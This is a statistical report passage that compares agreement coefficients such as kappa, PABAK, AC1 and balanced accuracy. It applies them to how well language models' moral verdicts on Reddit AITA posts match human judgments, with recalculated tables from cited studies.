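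Kappa peaks at about 0.56, when 35% of the posts are YTA. The peak would fall at an even split only if the two recalls were equal. The odds of YTA at the peak equal the square root of the ratio of the share of NTA posts wrongly condemned (10%) to the share of YTA posts missed (36%), or about 0.53 to 1.

The direction of the skew matters for the same reason. Kappa is 0.44 when 10% of the posts are YTA and 0.23 when 90% are. Raw agreement also drops, to 0.666, because nearly all the posts are then of the kind that these models often get wrong. A lenient model's scores would fall in the same way on vignettes in which almost every act is a violation.

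At 82% NTA, the Reddit kappa has lost only 0.01. This counts against a rule of thumb in Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, that the paradox begins to show once one outcome has a prevalence above 60%, and that a different coefficient should be used from that point on. The paper's curves assume that both raters are equally accurate on both kinds of case. A formula in Gwet's 2008 paper makes the same assumption and treats the two raters as fallible observers of a trait that is really present or absent. Even on these assumptions, 60% is an early point to give up on kappa. If each rater is right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of cases whatever the mix, and Gwet's formula gives a kappa of 0.64 at an even split, 0.63 when 60% of the cases are of one kind, 0.53 at 80% and 0.25 at 95% (calculated here).

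The bias index (BI) also changes with the share of YTA posts, even if the recalls stay the same. The models looked lenient in the actual data, where BI was −0.14. If only 5% of posts were YTA, the models would condemn 12.7% of narrators, more than twice as many as Reddit, and BI would be +0.08. The sign changes when about 22% of posts are YTA. When a model's overall YTA rate is below the human rate, the difference may therefore be due to the mix of posts in the sample rather than to leniency in the model.

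### When recalls change with the mix of cases

All of this assumes that a model's recalls stay the same when the share of YTA posts changes. This is safe if a researcher makes a sample more skewed by deleting YTA posts at random, since the remaining YTA posts are no harder or easier than before, but real datasets seldom become skewed that way.

One collection might have 5% YTA because its community condemns only flagrant behaviour. A model would probably recognise a larger share of those cases than the 64% in Li and colleagues' data. But milder offenders, whom another community would have condemned, would count as NTA, and the model may condemn some of them, which would lower its recall for NTA. Kappa could therefore rise or fall. Li and colleagues also removed contested posts, so on an unfiltered set with the same share of YTA, recall would probably be lower for both verdicts.

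The way a model receives the posts is another possible cause. A model that sees one post at a time has no information about how common YTA is in the sample. If the prompt includes worked examples, or several posts at once, the model may adjust its verdicts to the base rate. Human raters can do the same over a long session.

In epidemiology, Thompson and Walter's *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988) discussed how strongly kappa depends on true prevalence, but also cautioned that the quality of measurement itself may vary. For moral verdicts, researchers with access to vote counts can partly check for this by calculating the recalls separately for posts with lopsided votes and posts with close ones. If the recalls differ a lot, the reweighted kappas are only as reliable as the guess about which kind of post the new sample would contain.

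### Whether the paradox is a defect

Complaints about kappa and alpha have multiplied since 2013, according to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators*. Critics mainly object that good raters get a poor score because of the sample they were given. In an example from Gwet, two raters judge 125 cases. They agree on 118 positives, differ on seven cases and never agree on a negative. Their agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet writes is the opposite of what intuition suggests.

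*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains the critics' objection to kappa. Two raters may put most cases in one class because they correctly see that most cases belong there. Cohen's formula estimates chance agreement only from how often they use each verdict, as if they were always guessing, which nobody believes. It therefore counts much of the agreement that comes from their expertise as luck.

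Kappa's defenders reply that high agreement means little when disagreement is hardly possible. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, consider two raters who each say "yes" to 90% of cases. Each says "no" to only 10%, so they can differ on at most 20%. The lowest agreement they can reach is therefore 80%, which would be respectable on an evenly split sample but here gives a kappa of −0.11. Vach and Gerke say that kappa's decline with growing skew is "exactly what is desired". Vach had already argued in 2005 that kappa's dependence on prevalence does not matter. According to *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa*, his view was that this dependence follows directly from kappa's purpose of measuring agreement in excess of chance, and is no reason to discard the coefficient.

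Krippendorff defended the low values more bluntly in a 2013 reply on what he called "so-called paradoxes". In his example, two doctors use a test for a rare disease on the same 1,000 people. Each finds one person with the disease, but not the same one, so they agree on 998 people and kappa is about −0.001. Krippendorff held that such a test is "totally unreliable" and that no sensible person would trust a doctor who treated patients based on it. Gwet (2013) quotes the passage in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients* and disputes it. He argues that a coefficient of agreement should be high when raters agree on nearly everything, and that detecting a rare trait is a different question, which needs a different study and different statistics.

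Gwet also gives the reverse case, in which the disease is common, each doctor finds only one healthy person, and they agree that 998 people are ill. The coefficients are again close to zero, which he takes as proof that they are at fault and not the test. The case is less damaging to them than he suggests, because the table is the same with the labels exchanged and the doctors do not agree on any healthy person. Krippendorff could give the same answer as before.

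The critics' real examples often have this feature. Zec and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Agreement was 84% but kappa was only 0.04, which they call an effect of the paradox. However, one evaluator used the label "community" four times, another never used it, and the third used it six times. The second evaluator gave every trial the same label, and so could not agree with anyone that a trial was a community trial. A kappa near zero fairly describes how well these three could pick out community trials.

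Part of the disagreement is about what raters do when they are unsure. Hertzberg and colleagues model a mixture of easy cases, which both raters classify systematically, and hard cases, on which they guess. In their model, raters guess "yes" more often when "yes" is the more common answer. The estimated share of systematic agreement is 0.70 for Feinstein and Cicchetti's table A and 0.32 for table B, the same as kappa. So the low value in B need not depend on the assumption that raters guess all the time. Gwet instead assumes that an unsure rater is equally likely to guess either answer, which would mean that two raters who nearly always say "yes" cannot have been guessing much. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical)*, note that Helena Kraemer and her colleagues rejected Gwet's view, arguing that high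 reliability is hard to achieve by any measure when the cases are very similar. Gwet's assumption seems less natural for a language model, because a model that cannot decide about a post may well fall back on whichever verdict it usually gives.

The 5% row of the Reddit calculation is a good test of both positions. Here it is as 10,000 posts (calculated here).

| | Reddit: YTA | Reddit: NTA | Total |
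|---|---|---|---|
| **Models: YTA** | 320 | 945 | 1,265 |
| **Models: NTA** | 180 | 8,555 | 8,735 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The critics are right that the models separate blameworthy from blameless narrators as well as before, because the example holds recall fixed for both verdicts. A reader who saw a kappa of 0.53 in one study and 0.31 in another would be wrong to conclude that the second study's models had worse moral judgment.

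The defenders are right that the models' condemnations have become less reliable. In the actual data, Reddit also condemned 88% of the narrators whom the models condemned. In the skewed sample, it condemned only 320 of 1,265, or 25%, so someone using the models to find narrators Reddit would blame would be wrong three times out of four. To bring kappa back to 0.53 with the same recall for YTA, the models would have to cut their wrongful condemnations from 10% of NTA posts to about 3.4%. A model that matched every verdict would still score 1 on a skewed sample, but the same error rate on the common verdict lowers kappa far more there than on a more balanced sample.

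The amount of evidence a sample contains about whether a model can recognise YTA posts depends on the number of those posts, not their share. At 5% YTA, a sample of 200 posts would have only ten, but the table above has 500, more than the 431 in the real data. Kappa would be about 0.31 in either case. Too few YTA posts make the estimate of kappa uncertain and widen its confidence interval, but they do not by themselves make it low.

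How a researcher should use kappa depends on the question. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* distinguishes agreement, an absolute measure, from reliability, a relative one. A doctor who wants to know whether a colleague would give the same diagnosis is asking about agreement. Here, agreement is how often the models would match Reddit on the next post, which is 89% of the time when 5% of posts are YTA. Kappa is specific to these models and this mix of posts. To compare models tested on different mixes, a researcher can compare their recalls, or use the formula to recalculate both kappas for the same share of YTA, provided the posts are similar enough for the recalls to carry over.

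## Whether to replace kappa with PABAK, AC1 or separate scores for each verdict

Some researchers who get a low kappa on skewed data switch to another coefficient. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), annotators marked which moral foundations each Reddit comment expressed. Moral foundations are the broad kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness or sanctity, that one psychological theory distinguishes. Few comments express any particular foundation, and most of the Fleiss' kappas were low. The researchers then adjusted for prevalence with a coefficient called PABAK, and agreement on the same labels looked medium to high.

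### PABAK is raw agreement on another scale

PABAK stands for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed it in 1993 along with the prevalence and bias indices. They take the agreement table, replace the two matching cells with their average, do the same for the two mismatched cells, and calculate kappa on the result. In Li and colleagues' table, the 276 and 344 matches become 310 each, and the 155 and 38 mismatches become 96.5 each. Both raters now use each verdict half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and

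PABAK = (Po − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 2Po − 1.

For the five models and Reddit, PABAK is 0.53, the same as kappa, because the posts were split almost evenly. On a skewed sample the two can differ greatly. PABAK depends only on raw agreement, so it ranks models exactly as raw accuracy does, and a model can raise it just as easily by always giving the common verdict.

There is still a reasonable argument for PABAK. If a model's recall is the same for both verdicts, its PABAK on any mix of posts equals the kappa it would have scored on an even split. Kappa on an even split equals J, the sum of the two recalls minus 1. But the models in Li and colleagues' study had unequal recalls, 0.64 and 0.90. If 5% of posts were YTA, their PABAK would be 0.78, while their kappa on an even split would be 0.54 (calculated here).

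With more than two labels, the usual generalisation, which Gwet calls the G-index, sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. A researcher could therefore raise the score by offering a label that nobody uses, which would leave kappa unchanged. For example, 60% agreement gives a G-index of 0.47 with four labels and 0.50 with five.

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) use PABAK to describe how well human annotators agreed in three collections of text labelled for moral foundations. They also estimate how often an average annotator misses a foundation that is present. No answer key exists, so they infer the true labels with a statistical model that weights each annotator by estimated reliability. The raw agreement below was calculated for this report as (1 + PABAK)/2.

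| Foundation | PABAK, Twitter | PABAK, news | PABAK, Reddit | Raw agreement, Reddit | Missed by average annotator, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 91.5% | 55.4% |
| Loyalty | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 91% | 52.4% |
| Authority | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 89% | 56.5% |
| Care | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 83.5% | 42.4% |
| Fairness | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 82% | 40.9% |
| Any of the five | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 69% | not given |

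On Reddit, the three foundations with the highest PABAK are the three that annotators miss most often. This can happen when a foundation is rare, as sanctity seems to be. An average annotator finds sanctity in 44.6% of the comments that express it and wrongly sees it in 3.7% of the others. Two such annotators who err independently would agree on 93% of the comments without sanctity and 51% of the comments with it, where most of their agreement would come from both missing it. For overall agreement to reach 91.5%, which gives a PABAK of 0.83, only about 3% of the comments could express sanctity, and kappa would be near 0.1. This calculation is rough because it treats every annotator as average, but the high PABAK probably comes almost entirely from comments without sanctity.

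The category "any of the five" gets a perfect score in the news collection because the annotators supplied only positive labels. Every annotation therefore counts as moral, and the annotators cannot disagree. Skorski and Landowska warn that this makes the category unreliable there.

Agreement looks lower in other work on the Twitter collection. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports low to moderate values of Krippendorff's alpha for its 23 annotators, with noticeably lower values for loyalty, authority and purity (another name for sanctity) than for care and fairness. PABAK, by contrast, is about the same for loyalty and fairness. The comparison is loose because *Learning Moral Diversity* also distinguishes virtues from vices, which gives annotators one more way to disagree.

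The choice of measure matters much less when the data are balanced. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five annotators and several models judged 150 passages, 73 moralizing and 77 not, and Fleiss' kappa and PABAK showed the same tendencies.

### How AC1 estimates guessing

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa, but its chance term comes from a theory about when raters guess. Gwet motivates it with the two raters from the previous section, who agree 94.4% of the time but never on a negative, and whose Scott's pi is −0.03.

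| | Rater B: + | Rater B: − | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: +** | 118 | 5 | 123 |
| **Rater A: −** | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | 120 | 5 | 125 |

Gwet derives AC1 in four steps from the premises that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them answers at random, and that they answer at random on an unknown share of the cases.

1. A rater either knows the answer to a case, and is then right, or picks at random. Two raters who both know the answer agree, and not by chance.
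2. A random pick is like tossing a fair coin, so it matches the other rater's verdict half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the share of cases on which at least one rater guessed.
3. Nobody can observe that share. Gwet reasons that when a trait is very rare or very common, guessing pushes the verdicts towards an even split, so an even split is a sign of guessing. He measures evenness by the variance of a verdict, π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' rates for "+". Dividing by the largest possible variance, ¼, gives 4π(1 − π).
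4. Half of that is the chance term, Pe = 2π(1 − π).

In Gwet's table, π is 243/250 = 0.972. The estimated share of cases with a guess is 0.109, chance agreement is 0.054, and

AC1 = (0.944 − 0.054)/(1 − 0.054) = 0.94.

Gwet's own premises give some support to the third step, although it looks arbitrary. Suppose each rater says "−" to 10% of cases. Half of all coin tosses come out "−", so neither rater can have tossed on more than 20% of the cases. If they tossed independently, the share of cases on which at least one of them tossed is at most 1 − 0.8² = 36%. The formula gives the same figure, 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 36%. For raters with equal verdict rates, then, the formula gives the largest amount of guessing that those rates allow (calculated here). This fits Gwet's result that, under his model, AC1 never exceeds the true reliability when both raters guess equally often. The shortfall is largest,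 about 0.17, when the trait is present in half the cases and each rater guesses on about 35% of all cases.

### The dispute over AC1

Vach and Gerke point out that AC1's chance term, 2π(1 − π), is also the probability that two unrelated raters, both with rate π, *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. Scott's expected agreement and AC1's chance term always add up to 1. In the Reddit table they are 0.503 and 0.497, so the choice hardly matters there. As the verdicts become more skewed, Scott's term rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0.

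AC1 therefore rises with skew when raw agreement stays the same. In Feinstein and Cicchetti's tables A and B, both with 85% agreement, kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.32 while AC1 rises from 0.70 to 0.81 (calculated here). Yet in table B the second rater matched only half of the first rater's "no" answers. AC1 does remove the other paradox, since it is lower in table D, where the raters' rates diverge, than in table C.

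Vach and Gerke's most damaging objection to AC1 is that it can come close to 1 when two raters' verdicts are unrelated, whereas kappa is then always zero. Two raters who each say "yes" to a random 90% of cases have an expected AC1 of 0.78 (calculated here). If they instead disagree as often as those 90% rates allow, AC1 is still 0.76.

One reply relies on Gwet's assumption that unsure raters toss a coin. The expected table for the two unrelated raters, per 100 cases, has 81 joint "yes" answers, 9 mismatches in each direction and 1 joint "no". Two raters who each know the answer to 80% of the cases and toss a coin on the rest would produce the same table if the true answer is always "yes" (calculated here). Kappa is zero and AC1 is 0.78 under both accounts, but 0.78 is the true reliability, as Gwet defines it, only under the second. Because the counts can't distinguish the two accounts, the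 choice between the coefficients depends on what a researcher believes about unsure raters.

Gwet also tested AC1 by simulation. With 95% of cases positive and each rater guessing 5% of the time, kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32–39% and AC1 by less than 1%. Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet defined "true" reliability within the framework from which he derived AC1, so AC1 would be expected to come closer.

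Clinical researchers have nevertheless adopted AC1, often because it stays close to raw agreement. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, had pairs of raters, mostly psychiatrists, diagnose personality disorders in 67 patients. One pair saw eight patients and agreed on seven about avoidant personality disorder, which gave a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.86. Wongpakaran and colleagues count this in AC1's favour, but one of the two raters had diagnosed nobody with the disorder, so all seven agreements were that the patient did not have it. Eight patients are also too few to show that the pair could agree on who does have it.

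Wongpakaran and colleagues also apply Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, so one pair's agreement on schizoid personality disorder changes from "moderate" to "substantial" when AC1 replaces kappa. Vach and Gerke object that the labels were meant for kappa and that AC1 is usually higher. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* likewise calls the labels inappropriate for AC1, although it lists lower sensitivity to skew among AC1's advantages.

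### Testing the coefficients with a constant verdict

A study of language models needs a coefficient that shows when a model has not distinguished between the cases at all. A simple test is a model that gives every case the same verdict. The figures below, calculated for this report, compare such a model with the majority vote of Li and colleagues' models. As before, the results are reweighted to samples with 18% and 5% YTA while the recalls stay fixed.

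| | Models, 18% YTA | Always NTA, 18% YTA | Models, 5% YTA | Always NTA, 5% YTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| PABAK | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| AC1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |

At 18% YTA, roughly the skew of unfiltered AITA posts, AC1 barely separates five models that read the posts from a rater that always gives the majority verdict without reading them. At 5% YTA, that rater scores clearly higher than the models, and its agreement would be "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

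AC1 does worse on this test than the raw percentage it is meant to correct. The constant verdict scores higher than the models on raw agreement when fewer than about 13% of posts are YTA, and on AC1 when fewer than about 17% are. With 15% YTA, the models match Reddit on 86% of posts and the constant verdict on 85%, yet their AC1 values are 0.81 and 0.83. A rater who never says YTA lowers the average rate for YTA, which shrinks the chance term, so AC1 subtracts less for guessing.

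AC1 assumes that a rater either knows the answer or guesses at random. Gwet could defend it by pointing out that a rater who always says NTA does neither. But a language model that falls back on its usual verdict also violates this assumption, and a researcher can't tell from AC1 that it has.

### Agreement and recall for each verdict

Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein proposed another remedy for the paradoxes they had described. In a second 1990 paper, they suggested reporting agreement separately for positive and negative verdicts. For each verdict, *specific agreement* is twice the number of cases on which both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times they gave it between them. In the Reddit table, it is 2 × 276/(314 + 431) = 0.74 for YTA and 2 × 344/(499 + 382) = 0.78 for NTA. The calculation is the same as for the F1 score and treats neither rater as the standard. In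 Gwet's table, specific agreement is 0.97 for "+" and 0 for "−", which describes the raters better than a single score of −0.03 or 0.94.

Gwet responded in *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) that people expect too much of chance-corrected coefficients. He argued that these are summaries, and that a researcher who wants to know about one category can calculate any of them for that category alone. He thereby concedes that the overall coefficient doesn't show how well raters agree on a particular category.

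PABAK and AC1 can be high even when raters rarely agree on the less common verdict. In a study of language models as judges, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) had two people compare 100 pairs of answers in which one answer was only slightly better. They reported PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa because kappa falls sharply on skewed data. Raw agreement was 96%, PABAK 0.92 and AC1 0.958. But both people preferred the better answer in only one pair, and exactly one of them did so in four others. Specific agreement for that preference is 2/6, or 0.33 (calculated here). Zhao and colleagues report the count of one in 100 and use it to argue that people could not reliably see the difference, which a reader could not have worked out from the coefficients alone.

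When human verdicts are the standard, recall for each verdict is more useful than specific agreement, since it does not change merely because one verdict becomes rarer. But recall for a single verdict is easy to inflate, as a model that always answers YTA has a recall of 1 for that verdict. Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, includes recall among the measures that cannot be used to compare systems meaningfully unless researchers control for both prevalence and the systems' bias towards one answer.

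### Balanced accuracy, the Matthews correlation and B

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the recalls. For Li and colleagues' models it is (0.64 + 0.90)/2 = 0.77, whether 53%, 18% or 5% of the posts are YTA. A model that gives every post the same verdict always scores 0.50, since its recalls are 1 and 0. With two verdicts, balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks models in the same order as J.

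Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for this measure when a language model serves as a judge that counts how often something occurs. The judge's count includes both hits and false alarms, so if its recalls are the same for two sources, the difference between the rates it reports is the true difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.54, a true gap of 10 percentage points between two forums' rates of condemnation would shrink to 5.4 in the model's verdicts.

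In one of the real cases from Collot and colleagues, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations. Judge A found 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B found 47 and raised 69. Accuracy is higher for B (0.90 against 0.85), as is kappa (0.42 against 0.38, calculated here). Balanced accuracy is higher for A (0.81 against 0.75), and Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge. A is better for comparing violation rates, but balanced accuracy counts one missed violation as heavily as about 11 false alarms, because there are about 11 harmless responses for every violation. A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so someone who has to read everything the judge flags might well prefer B.

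The same weighting hides a weakness in the Reddit models. When 5% of Reddit's verdicts are YTA, the models' balanced accuracy is still 0.77, but only a quarter of their YTA verdicts would match Reddit's. Balanced accuracy also can't show that the models are lenient, because a model with a recall of 0.77 on both verdicts would get the same score.

The *Matthews correlation* does fall when condemnations are unreliable. It is the ordinary correlation between two raters' verdicts when YTA counts as 1 and NTA as 0. If a and d are the counts of the two kinds of match and b and c the counts of the two kinds of mismatch, it is (ad − bc) divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals, which gives 0.55 for the Reddit table. It is also the square root of the product of two J values, the first with Reddit as the standard and the second with the models. The second J falls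 on skewed samples, so the correlation falls too, though more slowly than kappa. If either rater always gives the same verdict, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero, though software often prints 0.

Shrikant Bangdiwala's *B* is calculated from a chart with a rectangle for each verdict. The rectangle's sides are the two raters' totals for that verdict, and inside it is a dark square whose side is the number of cases where both gave that verdict. B is the total dark area divided by the total area of the rectangles. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, which Bangdiwala co-wrote, recommends B over kappa, partly because B stays closer to observed agreement when nearly all the cases fall in one matching cell. This is hardly an advantage for someone worried that observed agreement is misleading. B also isn't zero when raters agree only by chance. If two raters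 choose between two verdicts by tossing coins, their expected table gives a B of 0.25.

| (calculated here) | Models, 18% YTA | Always NTA, 18% YTA | Models, 5% YTA | Always NTA, 5% YTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific agreement, YTA | 0.61 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Specific agreement, NTA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.52 | undefined | 0.35 | undefined |
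| B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

B fails the constant-verdict test even at 18% YTA. Specific agreement for NTA also fails it at 5% YTA if reported without specific agreement for YTA.

### Which score for which question

Raw agreement directly measures how often a model gives the verdict that people would give, and a baseline that always gives the dominant verdict on the same posts shows how good that agreement is. For this purpose, PABAK adds nothing to these two numbers, and its name may lead readers to think that the skew has already been corrected for.

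The two recalls measure how well a model tells blameworthy from blameless conduct. Balanced accuracy is a fair summary if a ranking needs a single number and the two error rates matter equally. If people will act on a model's condemnations, they need to know its precision for YTA, which is the share of its YTA verdicts that match the human reference, measured on a sample with a realistic mix of posts.

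Kappa remains the better choice for measuring how far agreement on one sample exceeds what the raters' verdict rates would produce by chance. The Matthews correlation will usually lead to a similar conclusion. When the raters are two human annotators and neither is the standard, specific agreement for the rarer verdict is most likely to reveal a problem.

AC1 is defensible when a researcher has independent reason to think that raters know most of the answers and choose each verdict equally often when they don't. This might be true of trained annotators with clear instructions. It probably isn't true of a language model that defaults to one verdict, and a researcher who reports AC1 for such a model should also report the AC1 obtained by giving the same verdict every time.

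## When raw accuracy overstates or understates agreement

Two things determine a model's accuracy on a set of moral cases: its recall for each verdict and how common each verdict is. If p is the share of posts that the reference labels YTA, then

accuracy = p × (recall for YTA) + (1 − p) × (recall for NTA).

The formula shows when a model that does tell the cases apart will score below one that doesn't.

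### The break-even point

A rater who always answers NTA has an accuracy of 1 − p. Compared with that rater, a model gains the YTA posts it catches and loses the NTA posts it wrongly condemns. It comes out ahead only if p × (recall for YTA) is larger than (1 − p) × (1 − recall for NTA), which rearranges to

p/(1 − p) > (1 − recall for NTA)/(recall for YTA).

This is the same as requiring that more than half of the model's YTA verdicts match the reference.

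For the majority vote of Li and colleagues' five models, the right-hand side is 0.099/0.640 = 0.155, so the break-even point is 0.155/1.155, or about 13% YTA (calculated here). If 10% of posts were YTA, the vote would match Reddit on 87.5% of them and the constant verdict on 90%. The vote's recalls would be unchanged, so accuracy would understate how well it distinguishes YTA posts from others. Always answering YTA would be more accurate than the vote if more than about 71% of posts were YTA.

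The individual models break even later than the vote, partly because the vote's figures exclude the 34 tied posts. The table's figures, calculated here from each model's published recalls, count every miss as the opposite verdict and hold the recalls fixed.

| | Accuracy, 54% YTA (the study's posts) | Accuracy, 18% YTA | Break-even share of YTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 77% | 84% | 16% |
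| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 83% | 17% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 69% | 82% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 | 69% | 80% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 75% | 25% |
| Best constant verdict | 54% | 82% | |

Gemini's raw accuracy is five points higher than o4-mini's on the study's own posts, but seven points lower when 18% of posts are YTA, roughly the share on AITA. The ranking reverses with the mix of posts because Gemini wrongly faults the poster in a quarter of NTA posts. Those errors lower its accuracy only slightly when NTA posts are scarce, but a lot when they are most of the sample.

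Someone who wants only to minimize mismatches, and considers them all equally bad, should prefer the constant verdict below the break-even point. Few people who ask a model for moral judgments have those priorities.

Abstentions can push accuracy down much further. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) tested recent models on a non-moral task with skewed labels, extracting six facts from police reports of road crashes. Always giving the most common answer matched the official record 76.5% of the time, while the best model matched it only 38.5% of the time. The models often declined to answer, and each refusal counted as a mismatch. Claude Fable 5 answered only 29% of the time but was right on about 95% of the answers it gave (calculated here). The order was reversed under kappa, where the constant answer scored 0 and the models scored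 0.10 to 0.28. A model that often answers INFO on AITA would lose accuracy in the same way.

### Seven models against Reddit

The posts Sachdeva and van Nuenen used come close to AITA's natural mix of verdicts. Of the top comments, 76.4% were NTA, 17% were YTA, and roughly 2% had each of the other three labels. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts from October 2022 to March 2023 so that the models would not have seen them in training.

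| | NTA | YTA | Alpha with Redditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75% | 12.7% | 0.34 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79.2% | −0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 |

GPT-4 came closest to the Redditors, with an alpha of 0.34. Random variation doesn't explain the disagreement, because GPT-4's alpha between two runs was 0.85. The seven models did better as a group. The more of them that answered YTA to a post, the larger the share of commenters who did too.

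If the alphas treat the five labels as unordered, GPT-4's raw agreement can be calculated from its alpha of 0.34 and its verdict rates. The expected disagreement is about 0.40, so the observed disagreement is 0.66 × 0.40, or about 0.26, and GPT-4 matched the top comment on 73–74% of posts. The calculation assumes that the published rates of 0.06% for NAH and 0.05% for ESH are misprints for 6% and 5%, since GPT-4's verdicts would otherwise add up to 88%. Always answering NTA would have matched on 76.4% of posts, so GPT-4, the best of the seven, would have lower accuracy than the constant verdict but a much higher alpha (0.34 against about −0.10).

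Llama 2's alpha of −0.29 doesn't show that the model tended to condemn the particular narrators whom Reddit cleared. As with the constant verdict, a difference in verdict rates is enough to make alpha negative. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe negative values as systematic disagreement, but they also suggest the likely cause, which is that Llama 2 answered YTA to nearly everything. A rater who gave verdicts at Llama 2's rates but in random order would match Reddit on about 15% of posts and get an alpha of about −0.40 (calculated here).

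Mistral's alpha of −0.52 casts doubt on both calculations, because with its verdict rates and Reddit's, alpha for unordered labels can't fall below about −0.38, even if the two never agree on a post. The published alphas therefore probably treat the labels as numbers. If NTA is 0, YTA 1, NAH 2, ESH 3 and INFO 4, and alpha uses squared distances, raters whose verdicts are unrelated to Reddit's would get −0.28 at Llama 2's rates and −0.54 at Mistral's (calculated here), almost exactly the published figures. If so, Llama 2 and Mistral still show no sign of opposing Reddit post by post, but GPT-4's raw agreement can't be recovered from its alpha, and the 73–74% should not be quoted as a finding. The numbering would also make alpha hard to interpret, since nothing about the labels makes INFO four times as far from NTA as YTA is.

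Newer models have replaced all seven. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight later models on 2,000 YTA and 2,000 NTA posts. The models averaged 66% accuracy, and GPT-4o scored highest at 72%. Giving the same verdict on every post would score 50% on that balanced sample.

Several studies from 2026 report how often models condemn narrators, but not how often they agree with Reddit. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, used 11,270 posts on which at least 70% of Redditors agreed. GPT-5 mini answered YTA 18% of the time, and three open models ranged from 4% to 25%. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) gives rates between 27.5% and 54.9% for 13 models on Li and colleagues' 847 posts, where the human rate was 53.6%. These rates limit accuracy, because two raters must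 disagree on at least as large a share of posts as the difference between their rates. Nemotron, the most lenient model at 27.5%, can't have matched Reddit on more than 74% of posts (calculated here). A rate close to Reddit's doesn't guarantee high agreement either. Gemini's rate was 51.5%, and it also matched Reddit on only about 74% of posts.

### A shifted threshold

A model may see which narrators behaved worse just as clearly as people do, but condemn more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each post gives the judge some amount of evidence against the narrator, and that the judge answers YTA when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, where H is the share of YTA posts condemned, F the share of NTA posts condemned, and z converts a share into standard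 deviations on a normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The *sensitivity* d′ measures how far apart the two kinds of post are for the judge, and a d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell them apart. The *criterion* c is where the judge's threshold lies, and a positive c means the judge is reluctant to condemn.

Cheng and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt that asked for direct advice, even if it was critical. The first two columns are their results. The other columns follow from those two, and all except the accuracy at 50% YTA were calculated for this report.

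| | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy, 50% YTA | Accuracy, 18% YTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.59 | 0.85 | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-4o, asked to be direct | 0.59 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.53 | 75% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.72 | −0.05 | 64% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Scout, asked to be direct | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.67 | −1.07 | 57% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 68% | 58% |

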